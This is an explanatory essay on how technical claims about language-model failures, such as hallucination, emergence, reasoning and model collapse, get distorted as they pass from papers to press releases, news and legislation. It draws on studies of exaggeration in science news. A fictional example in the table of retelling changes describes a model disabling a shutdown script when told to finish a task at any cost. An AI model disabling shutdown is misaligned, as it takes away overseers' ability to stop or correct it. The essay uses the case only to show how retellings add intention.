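# How technical claims about AI model failures change on their way to the public

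## What researchers mean by hallucination, emergence and reasoning, and how claims reach the public

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, go wrong in recurring ways. Researchers describe each kind of failure in terms of a particular test, with a specific model, set of questions and set-up. Company writers, journalists, executives and legislators then pass the description on to people who will never see the test, and it tends to change along the way. The following two sentences are an invented example.

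A paper might report that, without web search, Model M gave wrong answers to 31% (± 4 points) of 500 questions about minor historical figures, and answered "I don't know" to another 12%. The public might then hear that "AI gets history wrong a third of the time."

The second sentence doesn't name the model, or mention that the figures were obscure or that the model had no web search. A reader could reasonably expect the same system to get the date of the French Revolution wrong one time in three. A writer more favorable to the model could have reported the same result as "Model M gets most history questions right", which is just as consistent with the test (57% correct) but would make readers too confident in the model.

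Much of the public discussion of AI failures relies on the terms "hallucination", "emergence" and "reasoning". Researchers use each term more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, and all three are easier to understand with a basic idea of how a model generates text.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes training as repeatedly adjusting those strengths when the network makes a mistake. In the first stage, pre-training, developers train the network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. To write an answer, the finished model computes a probability for each possible next word, the software picks one, and the process repeats.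 The second stage, post-training, makes the model more likely to produce answers that human raters prefer or, in mathematics and code, that an automatic check can confirm.

Nothing in pre-training marks a sentence as true or false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain how this leads to factual errors. Models make fewer spelling errors as they improve because spelling follows regular patterns, but they can't infer a stranger's birthday that way. If the birthday appears in the training text once or never, the model has nothing to generalise from, yet a sentence containing some date is still a likely continuation. The researchers estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text was true.

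The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting ready-made statements into valid and invalid. When wrong answers far outnumber right ones, a well-fitted model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. The qualification "well-fitted" matters because a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would make no such errors, but it would be a very poor model of language.

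Post-training removes some of these falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest survive largely because of how developers grade models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a person's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, so over thousands of questions a model that always guesses ranks above one that admits when it doesn't know.

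A model produces true and false sentences by the same process, so fluency is not evidence of truth, though readers may treat it as such. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, suggests that a smooth, authoritative tone invites trust, but adds that the persuasive power of false AI output still needs empirical testing.

### The three terms

**Hallucination.** *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard early definition of hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The source might be an article to summarise or a sentence to translate. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the survey calls the hallucination intrinsic because the summary contradicts its source. If a summary of an article on COVID-19 vaccines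 adds that China has started clinical trials, and the article never mentions China, the hallucination is extrinsic because nobody can check the statement against the source. The statement may well be true.

Chatbots often answer without a source document, and researchers gradually widened "hallucination" to cover false statements about the world. Kalai and colleagues use it for "plausible falsehoods". The same output can count as a hallucination in one sense but not the other. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That answer is correct about the world but unfaithful to the passage, so it is a hallucination only in the older sense.

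Liu and colleagues propose that evaluators state the reference "world" that settles what is true, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false by that standard. Without such a statement, they question what "reduces hallucinations by 40%" measures.

**Emergence.** *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As the computation used in training increases, the score stays near chance and then climbs well above it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the score of OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation, then jumped at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the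 network). The score of Google's LaMDA jumped at 68 billion.

A claim that an ability is emergent compares models of different sizes on one test. It does not imply that a model taught itself anything or went beyond what anyone intended. Wei, Tay and colleagues also cautioned that better training data could make an ability appear in smaller models, and that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual improvement. Researchers still dispute how much of the apparent emergence that scoring explains. Emergence is not itself a failure, but it comes up in discussions of risk because an ability that nobody could predict from smaller models might be harmful.

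"Emergence" also has a much looser meaning. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, found no consensus on the definition. They attribute to the media a "tacit consensus" that the word covers whatever develops implicitly during next-word training. Almost everything a chatbot does is emergent in that sense, so calling something emergent no longer means it was surprising.

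In this literature, **reasoning** means solving a problem in several steps by writing intermediate text. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls this text a chain of thought, "a series of intermediate natural language reasoning steps" that leads to the answer. In one of its problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained a sample question with only the final answer, the model answered 27. When the sample answer showed its working, the model wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Developers have since trained models to produce long chains of thought without a sample answer in the prompt, and they sell these models as reasoning models.

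Researchers mostly judge reasoning by how a model behaves. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), the usual test is operational, for example whether a model can sustain a coherent chain of inference or revise a conclusion when new evidence arrives. These tests do not show what happens inside the network. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that language models should not be described as reasoning, because standard definitions of the term do not fit the computations they perform.

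People outside the field usually understand "hallucination", "emergence" and "reasoning" in their ordinary senses. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, a guide for language-technology researchers who speak to the press, points out that a person who hallucinates is presumably thinking, while researchers disagree about whether a hallucinating model is. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, go further and argue that speakers benefit from the everyday sense and can retreat to the technical one when someone objects. On their account, this can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as a word has two meanings, the audience includes both experts and laypeople, and institutions reward the grander reading. The account is therefore hard to refute in any single case, but it does explain why sincere researchers keep using words they would qualify if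 asked.

### What a complete technical claim contains

A claim needs five parts for an outsider to check it: the model, the task, the metric (what the evaluator counted), the test condition (the prompt, the tools allowed and any safety filters) and the uncertainty. The invented sentence about Model M barely meets this standard.

Real cases need more detail than the list suggests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, evaluators should report the exact model version, the number and type of questions, the scoring method, the number of runs and, if people provided the baseline, who they were. The name of a test can also mislead. When OpenAI reported on its o3 model, it used a published biology benchmark but replaced the multiple-choice format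 with open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but the score can't be compared with earlier ones under the same name.

Claims are most misleading when they leave out the metric. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, reports results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row below is calculated from the others.

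| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer given (abstention) | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |

A headline writer could correctly report that the newer model is slightly less accurate, that it cut errors by about two thirds, or that more than half of the answers it gives are wrong. A reader who sees only the phrase "hallucination rate" can't tell whether it means the third row or the fourth.

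Original reports of AI test results often omit details, so people who retell the results cannot pass those details on. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, the report lacked at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the work. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported, the outside group had provided 16.6% of those settings and the developer none. Only one party had reported on 98.2% of the pairings of model and test, so nearly all published scores have no score from another party to compare them with. A missing setting does not make a score wrong, but a journalist who wants to include the test conditions often has nowhere to look them up.

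### The route from paper to law

A research claim usually starts in a paper or in a system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and known problems. From there, it typically takes the following path.

| Stage | Who writes or speaks | For whom | What pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | University and company researchers | Other researchers | Novelty, publication, citations |
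| System card | The developer's evaluation and safety staff | Customers, officials, outside experts | Readiness by launch day, a record of promises kept |
| Company post | Researchers with communications staff | Users, buyers, reporters | Attention, a product that stands out |
| Trade press | Technology reporters | People in the industry | Speed and access |
| General news | Reporters and headline editors | The public | Clicks, a story that is easy to tell |
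| Executive talk | Company leaders | Investors, customers, officials | Confidence in the company |
| Legislative hearing | Witnesses and legislators | Colleagues, voters, the press | A persuasive, quotable position |
| Law | Legislative drafters | Courts, regulators, companies | Votes, and terms a court can apply |

LaCroix and colleagues describe how evocative terms signal novelty in academic venues, set products apart in company communications, make compelling stories in the media and suggest growth to investors. Witnesses obviously want to persuade, and drafters want workable definitions. McCaslin and colleagues observe that system cards often look like scientific preprints, but developers write them on aggressive commercial schedules and frequently omit basic details of method.

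Research on hallucination shows how a claim can lose detail on its way to the public. In a paper dated September 4, 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday, telling it to answer only "if you know". It gave three wrong dates in three attempts. A post published the next day describes "a widely used chatbot" giving three wrong birthdays, but omits the model's name, the date of access and the instruction, all of which the paper gives. Omitting the instruction matters most because a model that offers a date after being asked to answer only if it knows has failed more badly than one that simply guesses, so the post understates the problem. The two passages may describe separate trials, in which case the post is merely unspecific. The post also says near the top that GPT‑5 has "significantly fewer hallucinations", but its only GPT‑5 figures are for a smaller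 related model, gpt-5-thinking-mini.

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the use of AI in scientific work, warns that a missing caveat can determine how readers perceive research, because they often see blog posts and social media threads without the paper. Researchers also have reasons to reach this audience. Wilson lists public support for funding, influence on policy and the recruitment of students.

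Reporters later adopt researchers' terms. LaCroix and colleagues accept that a journalist who finds "hallucination" throughout the research literature may reasonably treat it as the industry's standard term. They also describe a loop in which headlines establish a framing that then feeds back into company messaging and research agendas. One of their examples is the headline "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans", where an executive's remark went straight into the news. The table therefore shows the typical order of stages, but some claims skip stages or move backwards through them.

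Few people or institutions specialize in bringing technical claims into policy. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) distinguishes producing evidence from synthesizing it and from forming a scientific consensus, and notes that AI researchers consider synthesis less prestigious than new findings. Older citation data also suggest that little technical research reaches policy. *Sci2Pol* (2025) includes a summary of a study that matched 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 against policy documents. The documents cited 0.93% of the publications in mathematics and computer science, compared with 12.34% in the social sciences and humanities. These figures probably understate how much research reaches officials now, because they predate ChatGPT and officials can use research without citing it.

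In the United States, anyone may submit comments to a federal agency that is preparing AI policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that universities, government bodies and civil society groups include more research and legal citations in their comments than other participants do. So what an agency reads about a failure mode depends partly on who comments.

Documents such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* bring claims directly from a large panel of experts to policymakers, but summarizing those claims still loses detail. The report's summary states that "new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably" without naming a model, test or metric in that sentence. The evidence also dates from before December 2025, so a legislator who quotes the report in December 2026 is describing models at least a year old.

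## How claims change in retelling, and how the change is measured

People who retell a claim may leave out details, make it sound more certain, or add a motive. The table below shows seven common changes, with fictional examples.

| Change | Finding | Retelling |
|---|---|---|
| A test condition disappears | Without web search, Model M misdated 30% of treaties. | Model M misdates 30% of treaties. |
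| One model becomes "AI" | Model M misread 40% of photographed clocks. | AI can't tell the time. |
| Certainty rises | In 20 long chats, Model M seemed to contradict itself more often. | Model M falls apart in long chats. |
| A correlation becomes a cause | Teams that use Model M more report more software bugs. | Model M fills software with bugs. |
| One metric replaces another | Model M answered 50 of 100 questions, 25 of them wrongly. | Only a quarter of Model M's answers are wrong. |
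| Intention appears | Told to finish a task at any cost, Model M disabled a shutdown script. | Model M fought to stay alive. |
| A severe finding softens | Model M invented a drug dose in 8 of 100 replies to patients. | Model M can occasionally make mistakes. |

A single retelling often combines several changes. "AI can't tell the time" extends one model's errors to all models and omits that Model M read most of the clocks correctly.

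Leaving out a test condition can make a model look worse than it is, as when a retelling drops "without web search", or better, as when it drops the "if you know" instruction from the birthday test. In the metric example, half of the answers were wrong, so the retelling halves the error rate.

### Comparing papers, press releases and news

To measure these changes, researchers collect a paper, the press release about it and the news stories that followed. Coders then answer the same questions about each text. Several later studies follow the design of *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014). Sumner and colleagues started with 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, then traced the paper behind each release and found 668 related news stories.

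When a paper reported only correlations, coders placed the main claim of each text on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is near the bottom, followed by "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase", with "drinking wine increases cancer risk" at the top. A story counted as exaggerated if its claim was higher on the scale than the paper's. The team also recorded advice that was more direct than the paper's, and conclusions about people that went beyond what a paper on animals, cells or simulations had stated. A second coder repeated about a quarter of the work, and the two agreed 91% of the time.

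Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015, this time with two coders for every text.

| Type of exaggeration | Releases from | Share of releases with it | Share of stories with it, if the release had it | Share of stories with it, if the release did not |
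|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation stated as cause | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal or cell result applied to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |
| Stronger advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |

The two samples agree closely on causal claims and animal research. The link between exaggerated advice in press releases and in news stories appeared only in the first sample, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice is the reason. For example, if a study associates chocolate with a lower risk of disease and a press officer adds that people still shouldn't eat too much of it, the coding sheet records that caution as exaggerated advice.

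The method has other weaknesses. Coders treat the paper as the baseline, so a story that repeats a paper's overstatement scores as accurate. The rates above count only claims that became stronger. That would be a serious gap in a study of AI, where a company may have reason to play a failure down. Readers may also miss distinctions the scale makes. Bratton and colleagues cite later work in which readers did not consistently distinguish "associated with" from "might increase".

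These studies also cover only some of the changes that matter for AI. The closest parallel is probably when a finding in animals is reported as if it applied to people, which resembles turning a test of one small model into a claim about AI in general. A coding sheet for AI failures would need extra questions, such as whether each text names the model and the test conditions.

### Who introduces the change

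These figures suggest that reporters mostly pass on exaggeration from press releases, although people often blame them for introducing it. In the 2011 sample, the rates for causal claims imply that about 70% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. The other 30% followed a release that matched its paper, so some of the exaggeration arises after the release.

This evidence is correlational. A scientist who oversells a result to the press office might also oversell it to reporters, and then the story would be exaggerated regardless of what the press release said.

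It is unclear whether press officers win more coverage by exaggerating. In the 2011 sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the rest, a difference well within chance. The replication found 57% and 56%. However, a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that causal overstatements in releases became less common after the 2014 study, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the study was the reason.

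Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* that scientists share the responsibility, because they approve university press releases. Scientists also overstate results in their own papers. Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania examined cross-sectional studies in the social sciences, which observe people at a single point in time and so can rarely establish a cause. *Narrative License*, a page from their lab, gives the sample as 194,631 articles. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, the team found causal language in 46% of the articles it reviewed, and the problem has grown substantially over two decades.

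The strength of a claim seems to depend partly on who writes it. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) covers more than 90,000 abstracts and reports that causal wording is more common among less experienced authors and smaller teams. In medicine, the 2014 paper by Sumner's team cites a study of how journals, press offices and 41 news stories presented randomized trials. Only four of the stories contained "spin" that was missing from the journal abstract.

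A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to assign blame. The University of California, Berkeley, headlined a press release "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things". *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?* (Cutts, 2026) describes the experiment behind it. Participants worked on fractions and reading questions with AI for ten minutes, then lost access to it. They gave up sooner than people who were never given it, in a task where wrong answers had no consequences. The study is about AI's effect on its users, not a model's failure, but the headline drops the test conditions, as retold claims about model failures can.

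Rachit Dubey, one of the study's authors, wrote that the press was misrepresenting the work and that this was not the authors' fault. The biologist Carl Bergstrom replied that it absolutely was their fault, at least for university press releases, because authors get the chance to correct them before they go out. Cutts agrees that scientists have considerable control over press releases, but not over the news.

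In health and social science, much of the exaggeration seems to enter before a reporter starts writing. It is harder to tell how much of it comes from scientists and how much from press officers, because a study that uses the paper as its baseline can't detect exaggeration in the paper itself. This distinction may matter less for claims from AI companies, where researchers and communications staff have the same employer and often write the announcement together.

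### News coverage of AI

There is less research on AI news. Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists, read more than 50 articles from *The New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, and compiled *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*. Several of the pitfalls match changes in the first table, such as attributing agency to software, misreporting what a study found, and giving a figure like "90% accuracy" without explaining how it was calculated. Others concern how a story presents a tool's limitations, such as mentioning them only in the last paragraphs or quoting the experts who raise them as "skeptics".

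One example is a 2019 CNN article headlined "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". The underlying study, a review of research on diagnostic AI, found that fewer than 1% of papers in the field followed robust reporting practices. An expert quoted at the end of the article called that finding the real message.

Kapoor and Narayanan intended the list as a checklist for readers and reporters. They don't report how often each pitfall occurs, and they were looking for faults, so their work can't show whether the CNN article was typical.

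In *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three trained coders classified 208 articles about AI from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. More than half mentioned shortcomings of the technology. Most articles contained neither hype nor complaints that AI had fallen short of its promises, but the complaints were more common than the hype. The researchers contrast this with years of claims that hype dominates public discussion of AI.

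The tone varied greatly with the people quoted. Benefits were emphasized in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, compared with 12% of articles that quoted no such people. Grand language tended to appear in one or two sentences, tied to someone from the industry. As in the health studies, the strong claims seem to come largely from the source. But reporters choose whom to call, and a reporter planning a favorable product story may call only the company. In 21% of the articles that quoted only interested parties, drawbacks still dominated because the journalists added their own criticism.

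These findings describe coverage from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release and the surge in AI news in 2023. Vicsek and colleagues also coded tone rather than accuracy. A gloomy article can misreport a study as badly as an enthusiastic one, and only a comparison with the original paper would reveal the errors.

### Summaries written by AI

Many people now read language model summaries of research, which add another retelling. Isch and colleagues tested five models, each on a sample of 100 social science articles from their study. In their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), they report that summaries can omit the original's hedges and add causal claims where the article described only an association.

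How much the model overstated findings depended heavily on its instructions. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that asking it to simplify a study or explain the practical implications often made the overstatement worse. Some other prompts produced summaries with fewer causal overstatements than the scientists' own abstracts. A headline like "AI exaggerates science" would therefore leave out the most important condition, which is how the model was prompted.

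Language models also greatly reduce the work of measuring these changes. Sumner's coders spent three to four hours on each set of texts. The Pennsylvania team used language models to code almost 200,000 articles, too many to code by hand. But a model that drops hedges when it summarizes might also miss them when it codes, so researchers still need to check a sample by hand.

### A worked example: model collapse

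The idea of "model collapse" went through several of these changes, and its mathematics is simple enough to check. The worry is that as AI-generated text spreads across the web, developers will train new models on the output of old ones, and quality will fall with each generation. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases, the "tails" of the distribution. In late collapse, its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

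They tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. After training it further on Wikipedia text, they gave it each passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had it write the next 64. They then trained the next generation of the model on this artificial text, which was as large a dataset as the original. They scored each generation by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text.

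Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 when training kept none of the original data. Mixing in a random 10% of that data at each generation led to "only minor degradation". In one example, the ninth-generation model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

**Why replacing the data matters.** The mathematical part of the paper assumes that each generation sees only the output of the one before. A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, shows the consequences:

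1. Draw n values from the real distribution and calculate their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean).
2. Use those two numbers to define a new bell curve. This is the "model".
3. Draw n new values from the model, throw the old ones away, and return to the first step.

Values in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean, because the sample mean is calculated from those same values. If the variance calculation divides by the sample size n, the estimate is on average (n − 1)/n of the true variance. Each generation repeats this loss, so after k generations the expected variance is ((n − 1)/n)^k times the original. With n = 100, about 37% is left after 100 generations.

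The theorem in *Nature* uses a slightly different calculation, dividing by n − 1 to remove this bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but the model still collapses, as Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) explain in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance, and such losses compound. The variance in a typical run therefore shrinks toward zero, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average steady. With n = 100, the median run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations.

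The time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size n, so Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse would take very long with a large sample, at least for simple distributions like this one.

Suppose each new batch of data is added to a growing pool and nothing is discarded. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves that the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of the original. For n = 100 that is 98%, however many generations follow, even if every later batch is entirely synthetic. The original values stay in the pool, and each new batch of the same size changes the total less than the one before.

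Some error remains if no fresh real data ever arrives. If every batch contains a fixed share of real data, however small, the estimates eventually converge on the true distribution. But convergence slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic, and it can become arbitrarily slow as the real share approaches zero. Turgeman and Tirer therefore still see value in filtering out generated data.

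Experiments with neural networks mostly show the same contrast. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Error rose steadily when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to that data. Adding data also gave later models more text to learn from, so the team ran a control in which the replacement datasets grew at the same rate. Error still rose, though more slowly.

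The result was weaker for a type of image model trained on photographs of faces. Its error rose slowly even when the old data was kept, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. Another limitation is that even the "real" data in the language experiment was synthetic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the children's stories.

The press began covering this research on model collapse from early versions, a year before the *Nature* paper. In August 2023 Business Insider ran the headline "A disturbing AI phenomenon could completely upend the internet as we know it". *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 *Scientific American* article, which warned that training a model on AI output, "even in small quantities, eventually becomes poisonous" to the model. Twelve days after the *Nature* paper appeared,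 France 24 asked, "Inbred, gibberish or just MAD?"

None of these lines includes the condition that the old data has to disappear. They also generalize from small models to AI as a whole. The *Scientific American* sentence goes furthest beyond the evidence, because in the *Nature* experiment, training on mostly synthetic text did only minor damage when some real data was kept. That experiment covered only a few generations, so it can't rule out a claim about what happens "eventually", but the later proofs count against that claim, at least for bell curves. Generative models have also continued to improve dramatically, as Turgeman and Tirer observe, although the web now contains a great deal of generated text.

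Shumailov and colleagues share responsibility with the reporters. They call the process "inevitable" and "universal", and describe a model as "poisoned with its own projection of reality". Their main figure is also confusing. In its caption, they describe new data being added to the old before each round of training and write that this happens on the internet, but their theorem assumes that the old data is gone. A careful reporter who relied on the abstract and that figure would probably have missed the difference. But the headlines also left out one important qualifier in the abstract, that the damage comes from "indiscriminate" use of generated text.

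Researchers also disagree about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Under one, any increase in error counts as collapse, while under another, error must grow without limit. Others concern the variety of the output or the loss of rare cases.

Two teams can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment with an image generator, error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The team that ran the experiment described the increase as model collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the plateau as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

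The *Nature* theorem has a similar ambiguity. It proves that the fitted bell curve narrows to nothing and that its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distance grows because the center of the curve drifts away at random, although the word "collapse" suggests that the narrowing causes it.

The definitions also affect how wrong the *Scientific American* sentence was. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a research team that says the harm generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks toward zero. The phrase "even in small quantities" therefore has some scientific support if any lasting harm counts as poisoning, but very little if poisoning means that the model becomes useless.

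Schaeffer and colleagues are not neutral in this dispute. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the 2024 experiments with accumulating data. In the position paper, the group gives more weight to studies whose conditions they consider realistic, and they acknowledge that others may judge those conditions differently.

They do take one form of the problem seriously. They expect models to keep losing rare material, with much of the harm falling on minority groups, but they don't know how quickly. A model could lose much of this material and still write fluently about common subjects, so a reader expecting gibberish would have no reason to notice.

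## How "hallucination" became the general word for AI error

Computer scientists have used "hallucination" since at least 1982, sometimes for a program's mistakes and sometimes for a useful technique. Most people now use it for false statements by chatbots. Some critics suspect that AI companies chose the word because it sounds more forgivable than "error".

### Two early meanings

The earliest known use of the word concerns programs that read text. Tait's 1982 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, described a program called Scrabble that summarized short passages. Like other programs of the time, Scrabble compared each passage with patterns its designer had written in advance. *Topic Identification Techniques for Predictive Language Analysers*, a conference paper by Tait, gives an example in which Jack takes a can of tuna off a shelf, puts it in his basket,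 pays and goes home. The word "tuna" makes Scrabble load patterns for eating in a restaurant, shopping at a supermarket and cooking in a kitchen. It drops the restaurant pattern after the first sentence and the kitchen pattern after the third, because by then the kitchen pattern has failed to match more of the story than it has matched.

In *Why “Hallucination”?*, Pearson (2024) quotes Tait's complaint that FRUMP, a program from Yale, settled on the wrong pattern and misread an entire text. Tait called the problem "the hallucination of matches" because FRUMP found a text that fitted its expectations, "regardless of what the input text actually says". He also objected that the program gave no sign of difficulty, and thought it would probably be better to produce no analysis at all. This is close to the modern complaint about chatbots, except that FRUMP's error was in reading rather than writing.

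Three years later, the word described something a program was supposed to do. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, a Caltech thesis submitted in 1985, Mjolsness (1986) set out to clean up noisy fingerprint images. He built on a network design by his adviser, John Hopfield. Each unit in the network adds up the signals from the other units, weighted by the strength of each connection, and takes the value +1 if the total exceeds a threshold and −1 if it doesn't. This repeats until no unit changes. If a designer can choose the connections so that the network settles only on clean fingerprint patterns, a smudged print should turn into a similar clean one.

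Mjolsness first needed a network that could produce clean, fingerprint-like stripes from random input, and called this stage "hallucination". The part of the thesis headed "A Hallucinating Network" describes progress rather than a fault.

Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used the word in the same favorable way in "Hallucinating Faces", presented in 2000. Their algorithm enlarged low-resolution photographs of faces, filling in missing detail with pixels that would be plausible for a face. Pearson points out that "hallucination" here described everything the algorithm added, not just the parts it got wrong. The result could look convincing but be a poor guide to what the person looked like.

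Pearson found no direct citation of Mjolsness in Baker and Kanade's paper, so Baker and Kanade may have chosen the word independently. Other computer-vision researchers used the word for filling in damaged parts of pictures and for generating new ones. In a footnote to their 2022 survey, Ji and colleagues describe this kind of hallucination as "something we take advantage of rather than avoid". Researchers still use the word favorably in work on faces and in protein design, where a "hallucinated" protein is a new molecule that a laboratory can try to make.

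### From curiosity to fault

In 2015, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who later helped found OpenAI, wrote a blog post about small neural networks that generated text. Its title praised their "unreasonable effectiveness". When one of the networks made up a plausible web address, he wrote that the model had hallucinated it. Nobody was relying on the text for information, so the invented address was a curiosity, and "hallucinated" carried little praise or blame.

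People relied on translation software, and by 2017 researchers had noticed that neural translation systems sometimes produced fluent sentences with no connection to the original. Researchers working with Google called these outputs hallucinations in a 2018 conference paper. Pearson quotes the paper's warning that even occasional cases could lose users' trust or give them "a false sense of confidence in a very incorrect translation". Computer vision researchers also began to use "hallucination" in a negative sense, for objects that an image-captioning system described but that weren't in the picture.

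In all these cases, an evaluator could compare the output with an input. Ji and colleagues kept that standard in their 2022 survey. For example, if a model repeats a real person's phone number from its training data, they count it as a hallucination, even though the number is correct, because it wasn't in the source the model was given.

They also found that researchers tolerated hallucination more in some tasks than in others. Summaries had to stay close to the source, whereas a chatbot had more freedom because it also had to keep people interested. Most translation researchers used the word only for output completely disconnected from the original, so a wrong date that would count as a hallucination in a summary might be an ordinary error in a translation.

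Ji and colleagues justified the term by comparing it with psychology, where a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real. Hallucinated text also seems real, because it reads naturally and appears to have a basis in the source. The analogy is mainly about how hard the error is to spot. It doesn't require the model to perceive anything, although the word suggests this to many people.

By then, researchers had already begun to drop the comparison with a source. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) lists 333 definitions by year. Of the 18 dated 2017 to 2020, 16 compare the output with an input or a reference text. From 2021, several mention no source, such as "the tendency of LLMs [large language models] to generate false statements". Many of these come from work on question answering and dialogue. The list is only a rough guide to the word's use, because the team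 reworded the definitions and inferred some from papers that others cited. But it suggests that researchers had widened the term before most of the public had heard of it.

### ChatGPT, newspapers and dictionaries

Companies were also using the broader sense before ChatGPT. In July 2021, Meta warned that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". On November 15, 2022, the company released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, with a warning that language models "are prone to hallucinate text". It withdrew Galactica two days later after complaints about inaccurate and offensive output.

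OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of "hallucination" outside computer science from before that date. Of the 333 definitions on their list, only 51 date from before 2023 and 282 from the first nine months of that year. Just over half of the definitions concern academia or health, compared with 23 that concern summarization or translation. The team's searches probably exaggerate the increase, since they often used the phrase "AI hallucination", which older technical papers had less reason to include. Even so, many people who had never worked on the original problem were now defining the word.

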